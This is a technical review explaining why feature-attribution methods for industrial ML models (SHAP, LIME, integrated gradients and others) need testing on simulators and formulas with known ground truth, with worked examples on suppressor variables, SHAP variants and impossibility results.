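# Testing Feature-Attribution Methods on Simulators with Known Answers before Industrial Use

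## Feature attribution, and why a plant cannot supply the right answer

Feature attribution methods score how much each input of a machine-learning model mattered to a particular output. They belong to explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), which studies how to make a model's behaviour understandable to people. Engineers apply them mainly to models too complicated to read directly, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees. In an industrial plant, the model typically raises an alarm or predicts a quantity that is slow or expensive to measure. The scores then go to the person who must decide what to do.

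An electric arc furnace, which melts steel scrap, is a convenient example. Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling*, simulated one with six settings: the lance oxygen rate, the oxygen for post-combustion, the arc power, the injection rates of carbon and ferromanganese, and the feed rate of solids. They also recorded the composition of the slag and the temperature of the melt. The target was the fraction of carbon in the steel at tapping, when the furnace is emptied. Suppose a steelworks fits a model to similar records from a real furnace. Before each tap, the model predicts the carbon, and a screen shows the prediction beside a ranking of the inputs: carbon injection first, lance oxygen second, arc power third. An operator who finds the predicted carbon too high will probably use the ranking to decide what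 to adjust, and will adjust the wrong input if the ranking is wrong.

Operators do want such rankings. The EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from a European research project that ran from 2022 to 2025, reports trials in power, pulp and mining plants. Power-plant operators who tried a dashboard for anomalies rated feature importance its most helpful part because it could direct a field operator to the location of a fault. The guidebook also notes that importance scores often rest on correlations, while operators think in terms of causes, and that operators often do not separate the model from its explanation. A run of good forecasts may therefore lead them to trust a ranking that nobody has checked.

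Article 13 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Where applicable, the instructions for use must also cover the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output. In critical infrastructure, the high-risk class includes safety components for digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but the list does not include steel furnaces. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* guidance, which refers to guidelines still in draft, counts AI pressure sensing in drinking-water networks as high-risk but not predictive maintenance for gas pipelines. The duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these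 systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) still gave the later date on 20 November. Article 13 does not prescribe a method of explanation or a test of whether an explanation is right.

### Six methods

Write $f$ for the learned model and $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ for the values of its $d$ inputs at one moment.

The **gradient** is the simplest score, the derivative of the output with respect to each input:

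$$g_i(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

Sensitivity, also called an effect, is how much the output changes per small change in an input. Software can compute it exactly for a neural network. The output of a model made of decision trees is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, so Kantz and colleagues had to use finite changes in the input instead.

**SmoothGrad** averages the gradient over $n$ slightly disturbed copies of the input, because the gradient of a complicated model can jump about between neighbouring points:

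$$SG_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The furnace study used a variant that averages gradients over the ten nearest data points, so that every gradient comes from a state in the dataset. Smoother scores are easier to look at but not necessarily more correct. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about the maps that SmoothGrad produces for images.

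**Integrated gradients** starts from a baseline input $x'$, moves in a straight line to the actual input, and adds up the gradient on the way:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, so they depend heavily on the choice of baseline $x'$. *An Interpretable Operator-Learning Model for Electric Field Profile Reconstruction in Discharges* (2025) uses a baseline of zeros, which makes sense there because a zero signal corresponds to no electric field. A furnace has no such neutral state, because zero arc power and zero melt temperature describe a furnace that is switched off.

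**LIME** (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) replaces the model by a straight-line approximation near the input. It evaluates $f$ at a set of points $z_k$, gives the closer ones more weight through a factor $\pi_x$, and fits a linear model:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_k \pi_x(z_k)\Big[f(z_k) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_{k,i}\Big]^2$$

The fitted weights $w_i$ are the scores.

**SHAP** (Shapley additive explanations) takes its rule from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payout among players. Here the inputs are the players. Let $v(S)$ be the average output when the inputs in a set $S$ keep their actual values and the others take values from a background distribution, usually a sample of past data. The score of input $i$ is the change in $v$ when $i$ joins, averaged over all orders in which the inputs could join:

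$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The scores add up to the difference between $f(x)$ and the average output over the background. Ten inputs give 1,024 sets, and each additional input doubles that number. Practical versions therefore either sample the sets or use the structure of the model, as Tree SHAP does.

**Accumulated local effects** (ALE) gives a curve for each input. At each value $z$ of input $i$ it averages the derivative over the states that occur together with that value, then adds the averages up from the bottom of the range:

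$$ALE_i(x_i) = \int_{x_{\min,i}}^{x_i} \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(X)\,\Big|\,X_i = z\right]dz - c$$

The constant $c$ centres the curve on zero. Because the average is conditional, it gives no weight to combinations the furnace never reaches, such as full arc power with a cold melt. ALE normally describes a whole dataset, but Kantz and colleagues turned it into a score for a single tap by computing it over the tap's ten nearest neighbours and leaving out $c$.

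### Sensitivity and contribution

The six methods do not all measure the same quantity, and a two-input model is enough to show it. Take

$$f = 2x_1 + x_2$$

at the point $(2, 3)$, where both inputs have a mean of zero. The sensitivities are $(2, 1)$: one more unit of $x_1$ raises the output by 2, and one more unit of $x_2$ raises it by 1. For the contributions the starting point is the average output, which is 0. The output at $(2, 3)$ is 7, and of that departure $x_1$ accounts for 4 and $x_2$ for 3. The contributions are therefore $(4, 3)$.

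The gradient and SmoothGrad return $(2, 1)$. SHAP returns $(4, 3)$, and so does integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. LIME can return either pair. A linear fit to the raw input values has weights 2 and 1, but if the software codes each input only as present or absent, with absent meaning zero, the weights are 4 and 3. ALE gives both kinds of answer, since its curve for $x_1$ has slope 2 and, once centred, height 4 at $x_1 = 2$.

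At this point both pairs of numbers rank $x_1$ first, so an operator who saw only the ranking would not notice a difference. At $(1, 3)$ the sensitivities are still $(2, 1)$, but the contributions become $(2, 3)$, which reverses their order. Sensitivity helps a furnace operator decide which setting to move, while contribution helps an engineer explain why a particular tap differs from the usual one. In this model, an input at its average value contributes nothing, however strongly the output responds to changes in it.

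Kantz and colleagues divide their methods along this line into effect-based ones (gradient, SmoothGrad, ALE) and additive ones (LIME, SHAP). Zhou and colleagues observe that the field has no agreed definition of attribution. Each method computes some mathematical property of the model, and calling that property "importance" needs justification. Still, a method that gives a high score to an input the model ignores is wrong under any definition.

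### Why the records hold no answer

Even if the steelworks settles on sensitivity, it cannot look up the true sensitivities in its own data, partly because inputs move together. Suppose the real process is $2x_1 + x_2$ and the crew always changes the two settings in step, so that $x_1 = x_2$ throughout the records. A model that has learned $3x_1$ and one that has learned $3x_2$ both fit every record perfectly. The true sensitivities are $(2, 1)$, but the gradients of these models are $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$, and no test of predictive accuracy on such records can separate them. Real settings rarely move in perfect step, but strong correlation with some measurement noise has much the same result, because many different splits of the effect fit almost equally well. Delay also makes it harder to tell which setting caused a change. In the pulp digesters that the EXPLAIN Project studied, a change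 takes several hours to show, and other settings may have moved by then.

Engineers could in principle separate the effects of the two inputs by changing one setting, holding everything else constant and measuring the result. They do run such step tests, within limits, but each test risks a batch and measures the effect at only one operating state, whereas an attribution method produces new scores for every state. Correct explanations of alarms matter most near the safety limits, where nobody wants to experiment.

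Engineers know the equations of most plants only in part, which is one reason they fit models to data. They therefore cannot skip the experiments and differentiate the equations to find the effect of each input. Kantz and colleagues generated their own datasets because ordinary ones do not include the true effect of each input at each data point. Zhou and colleagues likewise note that people use attribution to find misleading correlations that a model has picked up, but natural data come with no list of those correlations against which to check the method.

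### Checks that use only the model

Without an outside answer, researchers have mostly tested attributions against the model itself. A common fidelity check removes the highest-scoring inputs one after another and measures how much the output changes. Zhou and colleagues show that this check fails for an alarm that sounds if either of two thermocouples reads too hot, when both do. The alarm still sounds after the first reading is removed and stops only after the second is removed too, so the order of removal alone determines which thermocouple the check counts as useless. A related check retrains the model without certain inputs and compares the accuracy. If the original model used one thermocouple and the retrained model does equally well with the other, the check rejects a correct attribution.

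Removing arc power from a furnace model's input means choosing a substitute value, because the model still needs a number there. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, note that the substitute may create an input unlike anything in the training data. Part of the change in output then comes from the unfamiliar input, and the check cannot separate that part from the rest.

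Other measures avoid removal and use small changes. The infidelity measure that Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, which Kantz and colleagues restate, takes a random change $I$ to the inputs and compares the change in output that the scores $\Phi$ imply with the one the model actually produces:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top \Phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

For $f = 2x_1 + x_2$, the sensitivities $(2, 1)$ have an infidelity of zero whatever the change. The contributions $(4, 3)$ do not, because a change of one unit in $x_1$ alone gives an error of $(4 - 2)^2 = 4$. These contributions are correct, but the formula penalises them for not being sensitivities. A worse problem is that the gradient $(3, 0)$ of the steelworks' model $3x_1$ also has an infidelity of zero, although the real furnace responds to both settings. An infidelity of zero shows only that the scores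 match the model, which may not match the furnace.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that such checks are weak evidence even about the model. Quite different explanations of the same prediction can have similar fidelity scores, so a high score does not show that an explanation reflects how the model reached its output. They cite a 2026 review by Dembinsky and colleagues that found more than 400 metrics for evaluating explanations, in 41 families, which they take as a sign that the field has no consensus. Several studies, each testing a different selection of metrics, have all found that many of the popular ones are unreliable and give unstable results when the experimental setting changes. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute this largely to the lack of an external reference, and compare the problem to judging a clustering without knowing the true groups.

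Expert judgement cannot supply the right answer either. A metallurgist may find a ranking sensible even though the model relies on something else, because a model and a person can reach the same prediction in different ways. The power-plant operators' high ratings are evidence that a ranking is useful, not that it is correct. Zhou and colleagues recommended that developers test new attribution methods against ground truth before deployment. For a plant, that ground truth has to come from a process whose equations someone can write down and differentiate, whether a short formula or a full simulator of the furnace.

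## Two meanings of a correct attribution

Anyone who builds a test on a formula or a simulator must first decide whether the right answer describes the process or the model. The process ground truth is the true effect of each input in the process or simulator that produced the data. The model ground truth is the set of inputs that the learned model's output depends on, whether or not the model is right about the process. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues draw the same distinction and choose the model ground truth. In their view, an explanation should describe how the model produces its prediction, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation.

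The steelworks' model is $3x_1$, but the furnace follows $2x_1 + x_2$. The model's gradient, $(3, 0)$, therefore passes a test against the model ground truth and fails one against the process ground truth. An attribution of $(2, 1)$ would fail the first test and pass the second.

The two answers agree if the target is a function of the inputs, the inputs vary freely and the model has recovered that function. But many inputs in a plant are sensor readings rather than settings, and with those the model ground truth can differ from the process even if the model predicts perfectly.

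### A channel that measures only drift

Let $y$ be the departure of a furnace's melt temperature from its usual value. A thermocouple reads $x_1 = y + h$, where $h$ is drift in the electronics. A second channel shares the electronics but has no contact with the melt, so it reads $x_2 = h$. The drift has nothing to do with the melt temperature. The model

$$f = x_1 - x_2 = y$$

predicts the temperature without error.

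Suppose the melt is 1 degree above its usual temperature and the drift is 3 degrees. The readings are $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 3$, and the output is 1. The contributions, measured from a baseline of zero, are $4$ and $-3$, and the sensitivities are $1$ and $-1$. Both pairs give $x_2$ a large score, yet someone who saw only $x_2$ could do no better than always guess the average temperature.

Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the target, but a model uses it to cancel disturbance in another input. The gain in accuracy can be large. If $y$ and $h$ are independent and have equal variance, the best linear prediction from $x_1$ alone is $x_1/2$, which explains only half the variance of $y$, while a linear prediction from both $x_1$ and $x_2$ explains all of it.

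*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives the general form of this example, in which the suppressor's weight can be larger or smaller than the informative input's. If the second channel picks up only a tenth of the drift, so that $x_2 = 0.1h$, the perfect predictor becomes $x_1 - 10x_2$. The contribution of $x_2$ is still $-3$, but a ranking by sensitivity now puts the drift channel first, and an engineer who looks only at the top of the list will see little besides that channel.

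In their medical example, a blood marker reveals a disease, but its normal level differs between the sexes, while the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that sex is related to the disease. How often this happens in practice is uncertain. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) says that suppressors are widespread in real data, whereas the earlier paper says that their effect on explanations is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

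### Which methods credit the drift channel

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the answer by algebra. Their target is one of two classes, coded $-1$ and $1$. The input $x_1$ is the class plus noise, and $x_2$ is noise only. The two noises have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best possible classifier is linear, with weights

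$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\, c\, \frac{s_1}{s_2},$$

where $\alpha$ scales the weights to a fixed overall length. Whenever the noises correlate, the weight on $x_2$ is not zero. The drift example corresponds to $c = 1$ and $s_1 = s_2$.

They then derived what a range of methods return for this classifier. The table shows what the main ones return for the drift example at $y = 1$ and $h = 3$, assuming $y$ and $h$ are independent and normally distributed with variance 1.

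| Method | What it computes | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient; LIME on raw inputs | slope of the model | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients; SHAP, absent inputs drawn independently | contribution from a baseline of zero | 4 | −3 |
| SHAP, absent inputs drawn to match the present ones | contribution, allowing for correlation | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Permutation importance | rise in mean squared error after shuffling the input | 4 | 2 |
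| Pattern | covariance of the input with the output | 1 | 0 |
| M-plot | average output over records with this value of the input | 2 | 0 |
| FIRM | spread of that average over all records | 0.71 | 0 |

Their analysis does not cover SmoothGrad or ALE, but in a linear model both reduce to the slopes in the first row. All six methods from the previous section therefore credit the drift channel. So do partial dependence plots, which show the average output as one input varies, and counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest input change that would alter the decision.

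The methods that return zero all use the training records, including the correlations among the inputs. They measure how the output varies with $x_2$ across those records, and it does not vary with $x_2$ because it equals $y$. A version of the Shapley value that divides up the model's explained variance, rather than a single prediction, also assigns zero to $x_2$ if it uses one fixed model. If the analyst trains a separate model on each subset of inputs, $x_2$ receives credit again.

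The usual fidelity checks would not reveal the difference. Removing or shuffling $x_2$ makes the predictions worse, so a method that gives $x_2$ a high score looks faithful. Haufe and colleagues conclude that these checks share the limitations of the methods they assess.

The methods that return zero give wrong answers in other cases. If two thermocouples always agree and a model uses only one of them, $f = x_1$, then $x_2$ has the same covariance with the output as $x_1$. The pattern method therefore gives $x_2$ full credit, even though the model does not use it.

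These results hold for a linear problem with two inputs. Wilming and colleagues note that if the suppressor carried even a small share of the signal, the correct score would no longer be clear. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) addresses the problem in nonlinear models. Haufe and colleagues report that nonlinear extensions of the pattern method have done better on benchmarks.

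### Whether the credit is a mistake

An attribution to an input unrelated to the target can mislead an engineer who wants to learn about the process. People generally assume that an "important" input has something to do with the target. Wilming, Budding and colleagues turn this assumption into a minimal rule that an attribution method may call an input important only if it is statistically associated with the target. An engineer who wants to know why the melt runs hot, and reads that the drift channel accounts for $-3$ degrees, may spend a shift checking electronics that do not affect the melt.

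The association rule is only a necessary condition. In the drift example, $x_1$ satisfies it, but warming the thermocouple does not warm the melt. Haufe and colleagues make the general point that changing a model's inputs can alter its prediction without changing the real target. An operator choosing which setting to change needs to know how that setting affects the process, so a method that meets the association rule can still lead the operator to change the wrong one.

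An auditor, by contrast, needs to find which channels the model's output depends on. Suppose the second channel fails and reads zero. The model's output then rises from 1 to 4 and sets off an alarm with a threshold of 3, although the melt has not changed. Anyone with access to that channel could set off the same alarm on purpose. An attribution of zero to $x_2$ would hide this dependence from the auditor. On this view, $-3$ is the right answer, because the model subtracts the second reading.

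Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, provide the theory for the auditor's side. They distinguish an object's true features from the numbers fed into the algorithm. These numbers cause the output regardless of the causal relations in the furnace, and explaining the model requires no other causal knowledge. Wilming, Budding and colleagues concede that influence on the output is useful for debugging, but object that $x_1$ and $x_2$ cannot vary separately in normal operation, where real drift raises both readings and leaves the output unchanged.

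Both descriptions are accurate because they concern different changes. Drift in the electronics has no effect on the output, but a change in the number $x_2$ alone has a large one. The effect of drift is relevant to normal operation, and the effect of changing $x_2$ alone is relevant to faults and tampering. Users in critical infrastructure need to know both effects.

Even an auditor has to look beyond the model, because a high attribution score does not show why the model uses an input. *Feature salience* (2026) contrasts suppression with confounding, in which an unobserved variable influences both an input and the target. A model that relies on a confounder may fail on new data if the relation changes, while suppression often makes a model better. An image classifier might use a watermark as a shortcut to the answer, or only to subtract it from the object underneath, and an attribution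 map may highlight the watermark in either case. Haufe and colleagues describe a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute, which the model may exploit or may use to remove the attribute's influence from the other inputs. Telling these cases apart requires knowledge of how the data arose.

### The same dispute inside SHAP

SHAP needs values for the inputs that it treats as absent, and there are two ways to draw them. **Interventional** Shapley values draw them from the background distribution without regard to the inputs that are present. **Observational** Shapley values draw them from the cases that match the present inputs:

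$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{obs}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Here $\bar S$ is the set of inputs outside $S$. The two definitions agree when the inputs are independent. The name "SHAP" covers both because Lundberg and Lee (2017) defined the observational form and then computed the interventional one as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional form is itself the right definition.

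In the drift example the interventional values are $4$ and $-3$. For the observational values, the calculation starts from the average output of 0. Given only $x_1 = 4$, the best guess of the output is 2, since half the reading is drift on average. Given only $x_2 = 3$, the best guess is still 0. Given both, the output is 1. Averaging over the two orders in which the inputs can join gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(2 - 0) + (1 - 0)\big] = 1.5, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(0 - 0) + (1 - 2)\big] = -0.5.$$

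The observational form reduces the credit given to the drift channel but does not remove it. It accounts for correlation but does not necessarily recover the process ground truth.

The two forms differ more sharply on the steelworks' records, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ always move in step. With both inputs at a value $t$ and averages of zero, the interventional values are $(3t, 0)$ for the model $3x_1$ and $(0, 3t)$ for the model $3x_2$. The observational values are $(1.5t, 1.5t)$ for both models, which has some appeal to a process engineer because the models give the same output on every record. But this split is wrong about the furnace, where the true contributions are $(2t, t)$, and about the model $3x_1$, because it gives half the credit to an input the model does not use. Janzing and colleagues use an example of this kind, with two binary inputs that are always equal, as their main evidence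 against the observational form.

The interventional form also has a drawback. To compute $v$ for $x_1$ alone, it combines the present value of $x_1$ with values of $x_2$ from other records, and so evaluates the model at states that the furnace never reaches. The model has no training data for these states, so its output may be arbitrary. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the example of a 15-year-old with a driving licence. Rozenfeld still prefers the interventional form and regards extrapolation as a practical problem that better data or models can reduce. He objects to the observational form in principle. For two inputs, he shows that it equals the average of two causal accounts, one in which $x_1$ drives $x_2$ and one in which $x_2$ drives $x_1$. Neither account need be true, and both are included merely because the inputs correlate.

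*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third form for users who know the causal structure. This form sets inputs to their values by intervention and propagates the effects to the other inputs, so an input's attribution includes its indirect effects as well as its direct ones. Plant engineers rarely know the whole causal structure, but the author of a simulator knows it from having specified it.

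Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue from two experiments that neither standard form is right in general. In the first, they trained a model on loan records to predict default, ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value, and measured how far the predicted risk fell as they reset up to ten inputs, one after another, to their average values. The risk fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the observational one. In the second, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of the genes plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the others. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one.

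The loan result was almost certain in advance, because for a linear model the interventional value of an input is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much resetting the input changes the model's score. The gene experiment is more informative because it used the process as the reference. It also shows that, for learning about a process, the choice of model can matter as much as the choice of attribution method. When Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated inputs, interventional values did about as well as observational values had done for the lasso. Estimating the observational values had taken six hours, whereas fitting the elastic net took seconds.

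The question remains open in recent work. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) still describes it as a well-known tension. The paper introduces a method that estimates attributions from data and predictions alone, for users who have no access to the model and so cannot get attributions that are true to it.

### What SHAP and integrated gradients cannot guarantee

Even with the model ground truth, a score can be correct by its own definition and still not answer a question about the model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every method that is both complete and linear. A method is **complete** if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and either its output at the baseline or its average output over the background. A method is **linear**, in the paper's sense, if, whenever the model is a sum of one-input functions,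 $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, input $j$ gets the same score it would get from $f_j$ alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

Now suppose a user wants to know how the model behaves near the current state, for instance whether the output rises (behaviour A) or falls (behaviour B) when arc power goes up a little. The user sees only the attribution and answers A or B by any rule, which may include chance. The theorem states that

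$$\min_{f \in A} P(\text{answer A}) + \min_{f \in B} P(\text{answer B}) \le 1,$$

where each minimum runs over all the models with that behaviour. A coin flip achieves exactly 1, and so does answering A every time. In the worst case, then, the attribution is no better than a guess.

Two one-input models show why:

$$f_a(z) = z, \qquad f_b(z) = 3z - 2z^2$$

Both $f_a$ and $f_b$ equal 0 at the baseline $z = 0$ and 1 at $z = 1$, so completeness requires a contribution of 1 at $z = 1$ for each. But the slope there is $1$ for $f_a$ and $3 - 4 = -1$ for $f_b$. An operator who lowered the setting because its contribution was positive would reduce the output of $f_a$ but raise that of $f_b$. The proof constructs such pairs in general by fixing the model's behaviour near the point of interest and changing it elsewhere to give the attribution any desired value.

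The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the background includes values of the input outside the neighbourhood that interests the user, and a single distant training record is enough for that. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the chosen local behaviour with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Each way around this problem restricts the models or changes the question. If the model is linear, most methods recover its behaviour. If the user asks only about sufficiently small changes, the gradient gives the correct answer, but complete and linear methods are still not guaranteed to. A user who can run the model can also vary the input and observe the output. For a model with ten inputs whose output cannot change faster than its inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would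 be enough to test whether a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%. The test would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time and raise no false alarms.

A worst case may be rare, so they also looked at averages. For models of the form $az^n - z$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and mild conditions on the background, a complete and linear attribution differs in sign from the slope in a quarter to a half of cases. They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and varied each input by up to 10% of its range to find the true local behaviour. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing almost everywhere. Gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on the tabular data, which most resemble plant records, but not reliably.

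None of this means that SHAP miscalculates contributions. The experiments put a question about sensitivity to methods that measure contribution, and the theorem establishes that the one cannot in general stand in for the other. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show when it nearly can. They consider methods that are complete and linear, give zero to ignored inputs, and change only slightly when the model changes slightly. For a smooth model with inputs scaled to between 0 and 1, any such attribution equals the slope times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder:

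$$\phi(x, f) = \nabla f(x) \odot (x - x') + r, \qquad \|r\| \le \tfrac12 L_x\, d\, M$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication input by input, $d$ is the number of inputs, $M$ is the largest curvature of the model, and $L_x$ measures how sensitive the attribution is to changes in the model. For $f_b$, the slope times the distance is $-1$ and the remainder is $2$, which add up to the misleading contribution of $1$. For a linear model, the remainder is zero.

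### Testing on a restricted class of problems

Therefore, no test can show that SHAP or integrated gradients is a reliable guide to local behaviour for all models. A test on a simulator covers a narrower class, with particular equations, input ranges and correlations. A method may do well within that class, but its score applies only there. If the simulated furnace responds almost in proportion to every setting, while the real furnace's yield peaks and then declines, a method can score well on the simulator and still be wrong about whether raising a setting would increase or reduce the yield at the plant.

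The curvature in the bound is that of the learned model. A flexible network can bend sharply between training points even if the process behind the data is nearly linear. The test should therefore use the same type of model, amount of data and training procedure as the plant will. It should also reproduce the plant's sensors, because suppressors arise from disturbances that channels share, and noise on one sensor can shift attribution to another. For this reason, Wilming, Budding and colleagues recommend that simulations with realistic, field-specific ground truth become common practice.

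A simulator also spares the engineer from having to choose one ground truth and discard the other. For scores that measure sensitivity, the total error splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\Phi - \nabla F}_{\text{total error}} = \underbrace{(\Phi - \nabla f)}_{\text{error of the method}} + \underbrace{(\nabla f - \nabla F)}_{\text{error of the model}}$$

Here $F$ is the process as the simulator computes it, and $f$ is the model fitted to its data. When we use the gradient to explain the steelworks' model $3x_1$, the method's error is $(0, 0)$ and the model's error is $(1, -1)$. No other attribution method would correct the model's error. To correct it, the steelworks would need records in which the two settings move separately.

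## Test problems written as formulas or hand-built models

A formula can easily produce records in which every input varies independently, which are hard to get from a furnace. A programmer writes an equation for the target, draws random inputs and computes the target for each draw. The derivatives of the equation give the process ground truth at every point. Such a problem does not resemble a plant, but it takes only minutes to set up, and a method that cannot rank the terms of a short equation correctly is unlikely to do so for the settings of a furnace.

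### Data from a formula

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, set three problems of this kind, each with 5,000 cases, 20 inputs and three classes. Every class has a score, and the label is the class with the highest score after the addition of random noise. In the linear problem each score is a weighted sum of the first five inputs, and the other 15 have no effect. For a case of class $c$, the true share of input $j$ has a closed form:

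$$a_j = \frac{|W_{c,j}(x_j - \bar x_j)|}{\sum_{l=1}^{5} |W_{c,l}(x_l - \bar x_l)|}$$

Here $W_{c,j}$ is the weight of input $j$ in the score for class $c$, and $\bar x_j$ is the average of that input. These are the absolute values of the contributions, scaled to add up to 1.

The "sparse" problem also has five relevant inputs, but its scores are nonlinear:

$$s_1 = \sin x_1 + x_2^2, \qquad s_2 = x_3x_4 + x_5, \qquad s_3 = \cos(x_1 + x_2) + x_4^2$$

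The "interaction" problem has six relevant inputs and relies mainly on products, such as $x_1x_2 + x_3$. For both, Katakam finds the slope of the score by finite differences, moving each input up and down by a step $h$ of 0.0001, and multiplies it by the input's value:

$$\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial x_j} \approx \frac{s_c(x + h e_j) - s_c(x - h e_j)}{2h}$$

The vector $e_j$ is 1 for input $j$ and 0 elsewhere. This answer gives the exact slope but only approximates an input's contribution. For example, at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, each term of the score $x_1 + x_2^2$ contributes 1, but slope times value gives 1 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. SHAP with a baseline of zero would assign 1 to each input and be penalized for it.

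Katakam trained a neural network on each problem and explained its correct predictions with five methods, repeating the process with four random seeds. One of the methods, input × gradient, multiplies the output's sensitivity to each input by that input's value. The table gives the average rank correlation with the true answer, where 1 is a perfect match, followed by the share of credit given to irrelevant inputs.

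| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71; 6.6% | 0.52; 24.4% | 0.53; 40.2% |
| SHAP | 0.64; 16.0% | 0.51; 40.9% | 0.47; 49.6% |
| LIME | 0.70; 17.2% | 0.36; 61.9% | 0.23; 62.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56; 24.5% | 0.40; 45.3% | 0.43; 52.6% |
| Input × gradient | 0.52; 29.9% | 0.40; 46.1% | 0.43; 53.6% |

Among the established methods, LIME ranked the inputs best on the linear problem and worst on the other two, as expected of a method that fits a straight line. On the sparse problem, it gave 62% of its credit to inputs that are not in the formula, not far below the 75% that an even spread over all 20 inputs would give. SHAP led the established methods on both nonlinear problems, but still gave two fifths to a half of its credit to inputs that are not in the formula.

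AGOP-IxG is Katakam's own method, a filtered version of input × gradient. It first averages the products of the gradients $g_i$ over the training cases:

$$M = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^\top$$

AGOP-IxG then keeps only the main directions of this matrix, those with an eigenvalue above 1% of the largest. It multiplies the case's gradient by the filtered matrix, then by the input's distance from its average. The filter strengthens directions in which the network's output varies a lot across the data. On two real datasets, where no true answer exists, Katakam used a remove-and-retrain check instead. The check found little difference between the five methods and ranked AGOP-IxG last on one dataset.

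### When the trained model takes another route

Attribution methods explain the trained network, which may predict the labels well without using the formula that generated them. A mismatch with the formula can therefore come from the network rather than the attribution method. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows this with two training images, one per class. Each has one object in the centre and another at the edge, and either object is enough to identify the class. A network trained on the pair classified both correctly. Its accuracy stayed at 100% with the edge objects alone but fell to 50%, no better than guessing, with the central objects alone. A correct attribution for this network gives the central object no credit, but a test against the designed answer would mark that as an error.

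Katakam left out misclassified cases because the network may have used different inputs there, but a correct prediction does not prove that the network used the right inputs. On the nonlinear problems, the networks reproduced every training label, including those that the noise had made wrong, and then got only 84 to 85% of new cases right. Katakam attributes the gap to label noise alone. However, a network that reproduces noisy labels has fitted the noise, and having 14 or 15 irrelevant inputs makes that easier. Some of the credit that SHAP gave to those inputs may therefore reflect the network's actual use of them.

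The results for input × gradient suggest how large this problem is. Katakam's true answer is the slope of the formula's score times the input, while input × gradient uses the slope of the network's score instead. (The inputs are standardised, so their averages are close to zero.) If the network had learned the formula's scores, the two would have agreed almost perfectly. Their correlation on the linear problem was only 0.52, and under this definition of the true answer, the whole shortfall is due to the network's error.

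Part of the disagreement with the closed-form answer arises even when the model has no fault. Suppose class A has the score $2x_1 + x_2$ and class B has the score $x_2$. The label depends only on the difference between the scores, $2x_1$, so a perfect classifier can ignore $x_2$, but the closed-form answer for a case in class A still gives $x_2$ credit.

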